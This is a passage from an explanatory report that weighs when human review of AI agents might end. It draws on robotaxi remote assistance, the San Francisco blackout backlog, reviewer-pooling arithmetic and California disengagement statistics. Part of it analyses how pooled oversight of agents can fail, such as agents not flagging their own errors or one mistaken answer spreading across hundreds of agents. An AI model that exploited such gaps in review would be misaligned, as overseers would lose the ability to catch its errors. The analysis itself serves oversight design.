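However, a company doesn't have to hand over every task at once. Driverless cars have always had a limited service area, as Lee noted, and a company can limit an agent in the same way, for example to refunds under $50. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, expected that if models stopped improving, businesses would change their processes until the model received only work it could handle. A robotaxi company has much less power to change a city. The variety of office work is therefore a better reason to expect review to end at different times for different tasks than to expect it to last longer for all of them.

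### What the record of AI forecasts adds

Most recent forecasts of AI progress have been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, was one of the more accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of its pace.

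| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves a famous open maths problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, with formal validation still to come |
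| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most. But in the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Those forecasters were also close on several other tests, and were far too low only on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. The claim about "almost everyone" therefore depends on which forecasters are counted. The larger misses came in 2026.

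The FrontierMath scores are some evidence of reliability. The failure rate fell from 60% to 6% in about nine months, a tenfold cut, whereas Karpathy's team at Tesla took roughly two years to add each nine of reliability (90%, 99%, and so on). But a model that still fails 6% of problems has only just passed its first nine. Wrong answers on a maths test also harm nobody, and an average score is weak evidence about the worst cases that concern Vance.

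Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives another example of how capability can grow faster than reliability. In January she forecast that software agents would be able to do 24-hour tasks by the end of the year, and by March that already looked much too low. She also suggested that a project of many months may really be a bundle of tasks that each take a few weeks. Agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might then keep making progress on projects of any size, though she doubts that this will fully work. Errors still compound across the parts, so splitting a project makes it more manageable but doesn't make the agent's work on it reliable.

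Most of Todd's measures track capability or revenue, which don't show how often people have stopped checking the work. Customers pay for agents that they supervise, and when AI helps with a task, a person is still doing it. Forecasts about leaving machines unsupervised have instead been too optimistic, as Brooks's scorecard of industry predictions about self-driving cars showed. Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effect on employment by now, and that cautious forecast was right.

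## The case that supervision is pooled and thinned out, not ended

A third group doubts that human review will end. They expect a small team to serve many agents, with each person helping whichever agent needs it next and nobody watching most of the work. Driverless cars already run this way, though their makers and critics disagree about how much the cars depend on human help.

Karpathy thinks these companies have only moved the person out of sight. He told Patel that agents would have some equivalent of this hidden worker, but did not suggest what it would be.

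Waymo says its remote staff never drive. According to the company's *Advice, not control* (2026), they answer specific requests from the driving software, which can use or reject their advice, and they do not watch any car continuously. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who studies the safety of self-driving cars, doesn't accept this distinction between advising and driving. His *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that regulators should judge whether the car and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together.

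Andrew Miller, who writes a newsletter about transport, doesn't think companies should be embarrassed by remote assistance. In *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (2026), he compared it to a taxi driver radioing the dispatcher, which nobody takes as proof that the driver can't drive. But he and Koopman agree that the assistants will stay. Koopman mocked companies for expecting to need no assistants "any month now", and Miller argued that the variety of road situations is effectively infinite, so a company that waited for software to handle all of them would wait forever.

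### What happens when a car asks for help

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven American companies how they use remote staff. One of them, the driverless-truck company Aurora, had led the work on an industry group's 2023 guidance on remote assistance, according to Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026).

Waymo's reply to Markey is detailed enough to trace one request from start to finish. Miller's example of a confusing scene is roadworks where some of the cones have fallen over, making it unclear which lane is closed.

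1. The car's software finds the scene ambiguous and sends a request. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed.
2. Waymo's system passes the request to a free assistant who holds a certificate for that type of question. Some questions are as simple as whether the cabin is clean, and others involve suggesting a path around an obstacle.
3. The car stays in control of its own driving while it waits. The signal typically takes about 150 milliseconds each way to the American centres and 250 to those abroad. The average wait for advice, including the time a person needs to look at the scene, is "a matter of seconds".
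4. The software usually settles the question by itself before the assistant answers. According to Waymo, this happens with the vast majority of requests.
5. If advice does arrive in time, the software compares it with what the sensors detect, then follows, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car put off taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.
6. The assistant goes back to the pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

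A senior team in the United States handles collisions, the police and towing. It also has the only Waymo tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a trained team member can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

Tesla allows its remote staff to do more. They can suggest a different path, move the car a short distance forwards or backwards, and, as a last resort, drive it themselves. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and they cannot drive it faster than 10. Tesla allows remote driving so that staff can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. According to Miller, the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide also employ remote staff who can drive. Karpathy's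 description of people "beaming in from the sky" therefore fits some companies better than it fits Waymo.

Waymo's cars steer themselves, as the company says, but they can still depend on what a person tells them. The software can refuse a remote assistant's suggestion, but this safeguard is imperfect. A Waymo car once passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information.

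### How often people step in

The most important finding in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, is that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff step in. Waymo and May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, called the figures confidential. May Mobility added that companies count differently, so publishing the numbers could mislead people. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is "not material" because the software resolves most of them on its own.

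Waymo's argument has some merit, because a question that the car resolves on its own is poor evidence that it needs a person. But Markey also asked how often human input changes what the car does, which would leave out such questions, and Waymo withheld that figure too. Without either number, Markey's suspicion that the cars "still rely heavily on human intervention" and the companies' assurances are equally hard to confirm.

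The report also criticised Waymo for being the only one of the seven with remote staff overseas. About half work in the Philippines and hold local driving licences. One-way signal delays across the industry ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and there is no federal limit. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but it found none on remote assistance. An assistant who needs several seconds to read a scene loses little from another tenth of a second, so the missing help rate matters more than the delays. Markey asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate and began drafting legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

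Waymo disclosed that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any moment for 3,000 vehicles, which together drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic for scaling its technology* treated the number of assistants as an important clue to how often the cars call for help. Human Progress, a website that collects good news about technology, presented it as hard data showing that the cars are not remote-controlled. The number is good evidence of that, because one person cannot drive dozens of cars, but it is much weaker evidence about how often the cars get help.

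The ratios below are rough calculations from Waymo's totals, and Waymo has not endorsed them. Dividing 3,000 vehicles by 70 people gives one person for every 43 vehicles, but miles are a better measure because some vehicles are parked or charging at any given moment. Seventy people on duty for all 168 hours of the week provide 11,760 staff hours, so the fleet drives about 340 miles and gives about 34 rides for each hour that an assistant works. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock would take nearly 300 people working 40-hour weeks.

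To calculate a help rate from there, we also need to know how long a person spends on each request and how much of each shift the staff are busy. If requests take 30 seconds and staff are busy half the time, each person handles 60 an hour, or one request for every 6 miles the fleet drives. If requests take two minutes and staff are busy 30% of the time, each person handles nine an hour, or one for every 38 miles.

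| Length of a session | Miles per session if staff are busy 30% of the time | Miles per session if staff are busy 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3 | 2 |
| 30 seconds | 9 | 6 |
| 2 minutes | 38 | 23 |

All six results are consistent with the same 70 people and 3,000 vehicles. The fleet drives about ten miles per ride, including empty miles, so the results in the table range from about five sessions per ride to one session every four rides. Waymo says an interaction typically lasts only seconds, which implies that either sessions are frequent or staff spend much of their time waiting or doing other work, such as dealing with collisions. Some sessions, such as checking whether a cabin is clean, have nothing to do with driving.

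Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, is the usual comparison. According to leoc, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, sources told the New York Times in 2023 that Cruise staff stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. The commenter thought Waymo was probably far ahead by now. That may be true, but Waymo's staffing doesn't prove it, because 70 assistants could keep up even if its cars had a session every 5 miles. Each assistant would handle 68 sessions an hour, which would take 34 minutes at 30 seconds each.

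Chinese ratios are also hard to compare. Human Progress reports that China's regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, and have since relaxed the rule. Waymo has about one-fourteenth as many remote operators per vehicle as that rule required. But the regulators were worried about road safety and the jobs of millions of taxi drivers, so the rule reflected their caution rather than how often cars needed help.

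Waymo told Markey that better software had "materially reduced" requests for remote help per mile, but gave no figures. Motional, which develops robotaxis in Las Vegas, said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and account for about 6% now. If every other kind of request had stayed equally common, the total would have fallen by almost 90%. Motional gave only the shares, though, so some of the change could come from growth in other requests. The change still shows that engineers can almost eliminate what was once the main reason for calling a person. Motional also uses the plans its staff have reviewed as training data, so answering a request can make similar requests rarer.

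*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's fleet had grown from its February size to 4,488 vehicles by late November 2026. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week in California alone that September, close to Waymo's February total for all six cities. If Waymo still had 70 assistants on duty, each would now cover 64 vehicles, which would be a sign that supervision has thinned. But about 105 assistants would keep the February ratio, so the fleet's growth alone does not show that each car needs less help.

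### When many cars ask at once

A shared pool saves staff because cars rarely all need help at once. If 1,000 cars each need a person for two minutes an hour, at unrelated times, an average of 33 need someone at any moment. More than 50 need help at once less than 0.5% of the time, so 50 people are enough, or one for every 20 cars. A company with ten such cars would need two people to be equally sure of having someone free, or one for every five cars. Larger pools need fewer people per car, as long as the cars' problems are unrelated.

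On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the area. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but their software sometimes sends a person a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests had created a backlog.

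In a timeline for California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) said the first traffic lights went out around noon and caused its cars few problems. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests to staff rose far above usual, the staff fell behind, and some cars waited at dark intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. After the rest, somebody had to retrieve it by hand. Waymo pointed out that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, described over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that was the number of stops, not cars.

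The delays affected emergency services. SFCTA's summary of a March 2026 city hearing records that Waymo vehicles held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. City staff who wanted cars moved also had to wait in a queue. They called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

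Waymo's January filing is hard to reconcile with its February letter to Markey. The letter describes cars that keep making their own decisions and usually resolve a question before anyone replies. In the filing, cars that are unsure about a dark intersection "wait until their requests are addressed". Both descriptions could be accurate for different kinds of request. If so, the reassuring average in the letter combines many requests where the answer hardly matters with a few where the car can't proceed until it gets one.

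Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who helped shape the standard definitions of automated driving, thinks what a car does while it waits should affect how regulators classify it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argued that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, may belong at level 3 of automation instead of level 4. A level 3 system relies on a person to take over when prompted, and a level 4 system does not.

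Smith also suspected that the delays were partly due to how companies sort and assign requests, which can make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. Rough arithmetic supports him. Even if each of the 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second session, 70 people could have handled them in 50 minutes. The backlog probably arose because the requests came in a sharp burst, answers took much longer than 30 seconds, or many of the 70 were busy elsewhere or unable to take these requests.

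Queues also grow quickly once staff fall behind. Ten people who take two minutes per request can clear five requests a minute. If 20 arrive every minute for ten minutes, 150 are still waiting at the end, and the last of them waits half an hour. If requests are answered in the order they arrive, that last request could come from a car blocking an ambulance. Smith also noticed in pictures from that night that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Answering the car at the back of such a jam doesn't help until the car at the front has moved.

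Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". But by Waymo's own account, a design choice was partly to blame. The company had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it first deployed the cars, and kept them as the fleet grew. Checks that take staff little time with a few dozen cars can overwhelm them when hundreds of cars reach dark traffic lights on the same evening.

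Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights, and a way to mark a whole district as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. It also told the city it had a new system for prioritizing urgent problems. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, wanted the company to be able to bring in far more staff in an emergency. But staff hired for the worst evening of the year would have little to do on other evenings, so employing them would cancel much of the savings from pooling.

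Marking a blackout helps only with blackouts, but other companies described precautions that work whatever the cause. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and can take cars out of service when they become overloaded. Aurora's trucks pull off the road safely if nobody replies. In a paper he co-wrote two months before the power cut, Matthew Wansley, a law professor quoted by Smart Cities Dive, urged officials to check such emergency arrangements in advance.

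### One person for many agents

The same reasoning gives a simple formula for how many agents one person can serve:

agents per person = share of time busy × time between an agent's requests ÷ time per answer

If reviewers can be busy half the time without long queues forming, the formula gives these numbers.

| Time between an agent's requests | 30-second answers | 2-minute answers | 10-minute answers |
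|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 hour | 60 | 15 | 3 |
| 8 hours | 480 | 120 | 24 |

A company that needed two people to supervise each agent would do better to have those people do the job themselves, while many people would say that review had ended if one person supervised 480 agents. Pooling includes most levels of supervision between constant and none, so an employer can keep reducing review without ever announcing that it is over.

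The time a person needs to answer an agent's question can vary widely. Approving a refund outside the usual policy might take 30 seconds. When a coding agent asks someone to choose between two ways of storing customer records, that person may need ten minutes just to understand the choice. Motional's cars reduce this work by sending a proposed plan with the question, so the remote assistant can approve it. May Mobility's staff approve proposals that would take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. An office could copy both ideas, for example by having an agent send any refund above its limit to a person, with the reason and the customer's history attached.

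Pooling saves less when questions need specialists. Waymo certifies its assistants for particular kinds of request, and an office would want tax specialists for tax questions and programmers for questions about code. Each specialism then has its own small pool, and small pools need more people per agent, just as the company with ten cars needed more people per car.

For pooling to be safe, the agent must also recognise when it needs help. Suppose agents complete 10,000 tasks, get 100 wrong, and ask for help with 80 of those. The other 20 errors go through unreviewed, however good the reviewers are. Waymo's cars had a similar problem in 2026, when they drove into closed freeway lanes, and California ordered them off its freeways that November (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). A company that relies on its agents to ask for help would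 still need to check a random sample of the tasks where they didn't ask.

Making agents ask for help more often catches more errors but lengthens the queue. If the 1,000 cars in the earlier example asked twice as often, about 67 would need someone at any moment, and the 50 assistants would never catch up. The right threshold for asking therefore depends on how many agents share the same pool of reviewers, and a company that adds agents has to revisit it.

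Agents can usually wait for an answer, but one that stops halfway through moving a company's records from one database to another may leave some records duplicated and others missing. An agent that is bidding in an auction, or has just told a customer that an engineer is on the way, also can't wait days for a reply. Developers can prevent some of these problems by having an agent ask before it starts a step that it can't safely leave unfinished.

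Independence may be the hardest condition to meet, because a company's agents often run on the same model, log in through the same service and read the same suppliers' documents. If a large supplier changes its invoice format, 300 agents may stop with the same question within minutes. Fifty reviewers would clear the queue in 12 minutes if each answer took two minutes, or in an hour if each took ten.

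If somebody notices that 300 agents are asking the same question, however, one answer is enough. A manager could explain the new invoice format once and send the explanation to every agent, much as Waymo can now mark a blackout for all its cars in a district. This makes a surge much easier to handle, but it removes the protection of having many reviewers judge separately. If the manager misreads the new format, all 300 agents will process their invoices wrongly, and none will have a reason to ask again.

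## How long supervised driving lasted and what the disengagement record shows

Karpathy and Brooks estimated from memory how long each nine of reliability takes, but there is also a written record. From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements every year. In 2020 Claims Journal called these reports the American public's only standardised measure of the technology. If each nine took the same time, the average distance between disengagements should have grown tenfold at regular intervals.

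### How long companies kept a person in the vehicle

| Programme | First tests on public roads | First regular rides with nobody aboard to intervene | Gap | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, later Waymo | 2009 | 2017 near Phoenix, 2020 for the public | 8 to 11 years | Service in 13 areas, off all US freeways since November 2026 |
| Cruise | 2016 | February 2022 | About 6 years | Closed in December 2024 |
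| Tesla's Austin taxis | June 2025 | January 2026 | 7 months | Some rides with no monitor aboard, backed by remote staff |
| Aurora's trucks | 2019 or earlier | 2025 | At least 6 years | Self-driving trucks on Texas freeways |

How long Waymo used safety drivers depends on which riders are counted. Some of its cars near Phoenix had run without a working safety driver since 2017. But in early 2020, when the service there had around 1,500 paying users, Claims Journal reported that the cars usually still had one at the wheel. IIHS, a road-safety institute funded by American insurers, dates Waymo's public service to 2020 in Phoenix, 2022 in San Francisco and 2023 in Los Angeles.

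Cruise joined California's testing programme in 2016 (Hong, Min and colleagues, *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, 2021). It opened driverless rides in San Francisco to the public in February 2022 (IDTechEx, *California DMV Disengagement Stats Are In*, 2022). About 20 months later, in October 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024 (Bloomberg, *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, 2026).

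Tesla's seven months cover only the Austin service, which began with an employee in the passenger seat. Tesla owners had already spent years supervising its driving software in their own cars, and Karpathy worked at the company for five of those years. Tesla first planned to finish a fully self-driving version by the end of 2019, then by the end of 2020. Its gap looks much more like the others when it includes the years of supervised driving by owners.

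Aurora drove 13,429 autonomous miles in California in 2019. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* dates Aurora's self-driving truck tests in Texas to 2025. That spring Aurora ran trucks with nobody in the cab, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request.

Companies kept using safety drivers after the dates in the table, which mark only the first time a company could do without one somewhere. In February 2022, when Waymo had been serving the public in Phoenix for more than a year, it got permission to charge for rides in San Francisco, but only with a safety driver at the wheel. Waymo told California's utilities regulator that it had been admitted to the regulator's four passenger programmes one at a time between July 2019 and August 2023. In 2025, sixteen years after Google's first tests, companies in California still drove about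 4.8 million test miles with a safety driver, calculated by subtracting the driverless miles from the total in the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

Progress toward unsupervised driving can also be reversed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Waymo then stopped using freeways in all five of the areas where it had done so (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Under rules that took effect in April 2026, the DMV can also order a company to put a test driver back in its cars.

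### Waymo's figures, year by year

The table shows how many miles Waymo drove in California with a safety driver for each disengagement it reported. California's reporting year runs from December to November.

| Year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | – | about 1,250 |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 352,545 | 63 | 5,596 |
| 2018 | 1.2 million | about 110 | 11,017 |
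| 2019 | over 1.4 million | about 110 | 13,219 |
| 2020 | 628,839 | 21 | 29,945 |
| 2021 | 2.3 million | about 290 | about 8,000 |
| 2022 | – | – | about 17,000 |
| 2023 | 3,669,962 | 212 | 17,311 |
| 2024 | – | – | below 19,234 |
| 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |

The 2015 figure comes from a rounded rate in Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements*. The 2016 and 2017 figures are from The Robot Report, the 2018 figure is from Waymo (2019), and the 2019 and 2020 figures are from Crowe (2021), *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*. The 2023 figure is from The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). The 2025 figure is from Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, which reports that Waymo did better than in 2024 but gives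 no 2024 figure.

Each tenfold rise in miles per disengagement adds one nine of reliability, measured per mile. The number of years per nine is the length of a period divided by the base-10 logarithm of the improvement over it. From 2015 to 2019, miles per disengagement rose by a factor of 10.6. The logarithm of 10.6 is 1.02, so the pace was 4 ÷ 1.02, or 3.9 years per nine.

| Period | Change in miles per disengagement | Years per nine at that pace |
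|---|---|---|
| 2015–2016 | 4.1 times | 1.6 |
| 2016–2019 | 2.6 times | 7.3 |
| 2015–2019 | 10.6 times | 3.9 |
| 2015–2020 | 24 times | 3.6 |
| 2021–2025 | 2.4 times | 10.5 |
| 2019–2025 | 1.5 times | 37 |
| 2015–2025 | 15 times | 8.4 |

At Waymo's rate of improvement, gaining a nine of reliability (a tenfold cut in the failure rate) takes from 1.6 to 37 years, depending on the years chosen. A reader could cite 2016 to support Karpathy's pace of about two years per nine, or the period since 2021 to support Brooks's ten years.

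We need at least two complete nines to check whether each takes as long as the one before. Waymo's figures contain only one, from 1,250 miles per disengagement to 12,500, a level it passed in 2019. The next would have ended at 125,000 miles, and the company has never reported as much as a quarter of that.

The 2020 peak is also uncertain, because the pandemic stopped testing for part of that year and Waymo reported only 21 disengagements. If disengagements happen at random, a count of 21 is consistent with a true average of anywhere from about 20,000 to 48,000 miles per disengagement. The low end is close to what Waymo reported in 2025.

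In 2021, Waymo's miles per disengagement fell by almost three-quarters on more than three times the previous year's mileage, a drop that chance can't explain. IDTechEx, a market research firm, noted that Waymo had moved much more of its testing into San Francisco, and suspected that dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians caused the drop. Waymo had warned in a 2019 post that new territory and new skills would bring new disengagements. It called these "actually a good thing" because each one reveals a problem to fix.

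Moving tests to harder roads can hide a large improvement in the software. Suppose a company divides its test miles equally between a suburb, where its cars disengage every 100,000 miles, and a city centre, where they disengage every 10,000. It will report about 18,200 miles per disengagement. The next year its software improves, and its cars disengage half as often in both places. The company opens a commercial service in the suburb, whose miles no longer count as testing, and does all its testing in the city. It now reports 20,000 miles per disengagement, only 10% more than the year before.

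### Cruise, Nuro and the industry totals

Cruise is a better test than Waymo of whether each tenfold gain takes the same amount of time, because it did its California testing mainly in San Francisco from the start. It reported 1,214 miles per disengagement in 2017, 12,221 in 2019, 28,520 in 2020, 41,700 in 2021 and nearly 96,000 in 2022. The first tenfold gain took two years. Over the next three years the figure rose almost eightfold, a pace at which a tenfold gain would take about 3.4 years.

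Cruise's improvement probably slowed somewhat, though it may have barely slowed at all. The 2022 figure is based on nine disengagements in about 863,000 miles. Allowing for chance in that count, the later pace could have been anywhere from 2.4 to 4.9 years for each tenfold drop in the disengagement rate.

Cruise's record also shows that disengagement counts can be misleading. In 2023 the company reported no disengagements over more than 2.6 million test miles, yet California suspended its permits that year. The count did not include the frequent remote help that its cars reportedly received.

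Nuro, which is developing a robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, reported 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles in 2024 and 244 in 157,561 miles in 2025. Its average distance between disengagements fell from 2,044 miles to 646, a loss of half a nine in one year, and the counts are too large for chance to explain the drop. Consumer Watchdog, which was campaigning against a ballot measure that Uber had filed, took the drop as a sign that the technology was unproven. A change of vehicle, routes or reporting policy could have the same effect, and the totals aren't enough to identify the cause.

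The figures for the whole industry jump around even more.

| Year | Total test miles | With a safety driver | Driverless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 9,068,861 | 5,801,069 | 3,267,792 |
| 2024 | 4,498,066 | 3,945,171 | 552,895 |
| 2025 | over 9 million | about 4.8 million | about 4.2 million |

Total mileage halved in 2024, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), and then doubled. Most of the 2024 drop was in driverless testing. Cruise alone had driven about two million driverless miles in 2023, before it lost its permits, and Waymo had driven 1.2 million. These changes reflect companies entering and leaving the testing programme and have little to do with how well anyone's cars drove.

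An industry average of disengagements would also be a poor measure of progress, because one company can skew it. Companies reported 6,570 disengagements in 2023. Apple reported almost half of them but drove only 5% of the miles. When Apple stopped testing, the average would have improved sharply even if no car drove any better.

IDTechEx tried to avoid this problem by following the three best companies. It found that their miles per disengagement had more than doubled every year from 2015 until 2021, when growth slowed to 1.5 times. But the top three changed, and selecting each year's best performers partly selects for luck. When Waymo dropped to seventh in 2021, DiDi took a place in the top three with 41,000 miles and one disengagement. A second disengagement would have halved DiDi's miles per disengagement. IDTechEx made the same point about AutoX, that year's leader, which also had only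 one.

### What a disengagement does and does not measure

Companies have a lot of freedom in choosing which disengagements to report. A safety driver may take over because the car seems about to make a mistake, and a simulation may later show that it would have coped. Some companies report that takeover and others don't, according to The Robot Report. Cruise's announcement of its 2020 results referred throughout to "reportable" disengagements.

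Safety drivers started 191 of the 212 disengagements Waymo reported in 2023, so nervous drivers can raise the count. Chris Urmson, a former head of Google's project who was then running Aurora, told Claims Journal he worried that drivers might feel pressure not to take over if the public judged their company by its disengagement rate. That would lower the rate but make testing more dangerous.

Takeovers also vary in importance, but California's totals count each one equally. In Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), Templeton lists what replaying a takeover might reveal: a driver who was needlessly worried, a mistake by someone else on the road, a harmless error such as drifting out of an empty lane, or a crash that the driver prevented. He thought Waymo's cars truly needed a takeover far less often than once every 11,000 miles. Hardware faults caused 13 of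 Waymo's 63 disengagements in 2017, and excluding them raises the average distance between disengagements from 5,596 miles to about 7,050.

Some errors in the disengagement record make the cars look safer than they are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that a count of takeovers misses dangerous driving in which nobody took over. If a car misreads a sign and the safety driver doesn't notice, the count stays the same. A log of reviewers' corrections to an AI agent's work has the same problem, because it leaves out every error the reviewers missed.

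California's disengagement record also leaves out testing in other states, where Waymo did most of its driving. In 2017 Waymo drove nearly two million autonomous miles, about 18% of them in California. It had moved much of its testing to Phoenix, and its California mileage fell by almost half.

Commercial driving was also exempt from disengagement reporting, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California under its commercial permit between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, and did not have to report disengagements during them. Waymo says it had driven 170.7 million miles nationally without a human driver by the end of 2025. The 3.3 million test miles behind its 2025 disengagement figure are a small sample of its driving, and probably an unusually hard one, because the company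 no longer needs a safety driver on the roads it knows best.

The companies made many of these objections themselves, which they had an interest in doing. In February 2019, Waymo presented the halving of its disengagement rate as a sign that its cars were getting better. A year later, it said the measure "does not provide relevant insights" into what the cars could do. Its rate had just improved again, so it wasn't simply excusing a bad year. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specialises in autonomous vehicles, told Claims Journal that some of the industry's objections were valid but others seemed "disingenuous", since companies could have explained each disengagement more fully.

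### Two analyses of the same two years

Annual averages don't show how failure rates change within a year. From December 2017, companies had to give the date of each disengagement, and Hong and colleagues used these dates to estimate how failure rates changed over the 24 months to November 2019. Their data covered 479 disengagements in about 4.3 million miles driven by Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox.

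They treated disengagements as random events whose rate can change over time. For vehicle *i* on day *t*, the expected rate is

λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

where xᵢ(t) is the distance the vehicle drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the number of disengagements per thousand miles. If the software is improving, λ₀(t) falls. This adjustment matters because a company that doubles its mileage should expect twice as many disengagements even if its cars are no worse.

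The team fitted three standard curves from software engineering, in which the failure rate changes as programmers find and fix faults. As a check, they also fitted a flexible curve that makes fewer assumptions. In a further test, they found no sign that some vehicles in a fleet were worse than others.

Waymo's estimated disengagement rate fell from about 0.1 per thousand miles to 0.05 over two years, and Cruise's fell from 0.2 to 0.05. Pony AI's fell from 10 to 0.1, but all of its early disengagements came from two cars that had hardly driven. Zoox's stayed at about 0.6. Adding a "nine" of reliability, which means cutting disengagements tenfold, would take 6.6 years at Waymo's pace and 3.3 years at Cruise's.

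*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* reanalyzed the same data with a simpler model. It totaled each company's disengagements by month and assumed that the rate per mile changed by a constant percentage every month. The month-to-month variance in Waymo's disengagements was about twice what chance would predict, so the analysis allowed for clustering by widening the margin of error by a factor of the square root of two.

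The table converts its monthly trends into years per nine. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published margins of error.

| Company | Disengagements | Monthly change in rate | Years per nine | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | −2.1% | 9.1 | 3.7 to no improvement |
| Cruise | 154 | −7.0% | 2.7 | 2.0 to 4.0 |
| Pony AI | 43 | −13.6% | 1.3 | 0.8 to 3.0 |
| Zoox | 58 | +0.8% | – | 5.2 to no improvement |

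Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved, but Waymo's trend is too uncertain to distinguish from no change. The earlier study found improvement in the same 224 Waymo disengagements, while the later, more cautious analysis supports "keep monitoring." The later analysis accounts for disengagements clustering in some months, but the earlier study has the advantage of exact dates and data on individual vehicles.

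Neither analysis can show whether later nines take longer. The simpler model assumes a constant percentage fall each month, which amounts to assuming that every nine takes the same time, so it can estimate the pace but not test whether the pace held. Two years is also too short a period, since only Pony AI gained a whole nine in that time.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applied eight models for predicting the next disengagement to 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months. The models disagreed, and most consistently predicted the next disengagement too late or too early. After correction for these errors, the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. If disengagements occur randomly at a constant rate, that implies an average of 10,000 to 11,500 miles, consistent with the 11,017 that Waymo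 reported for 2018.

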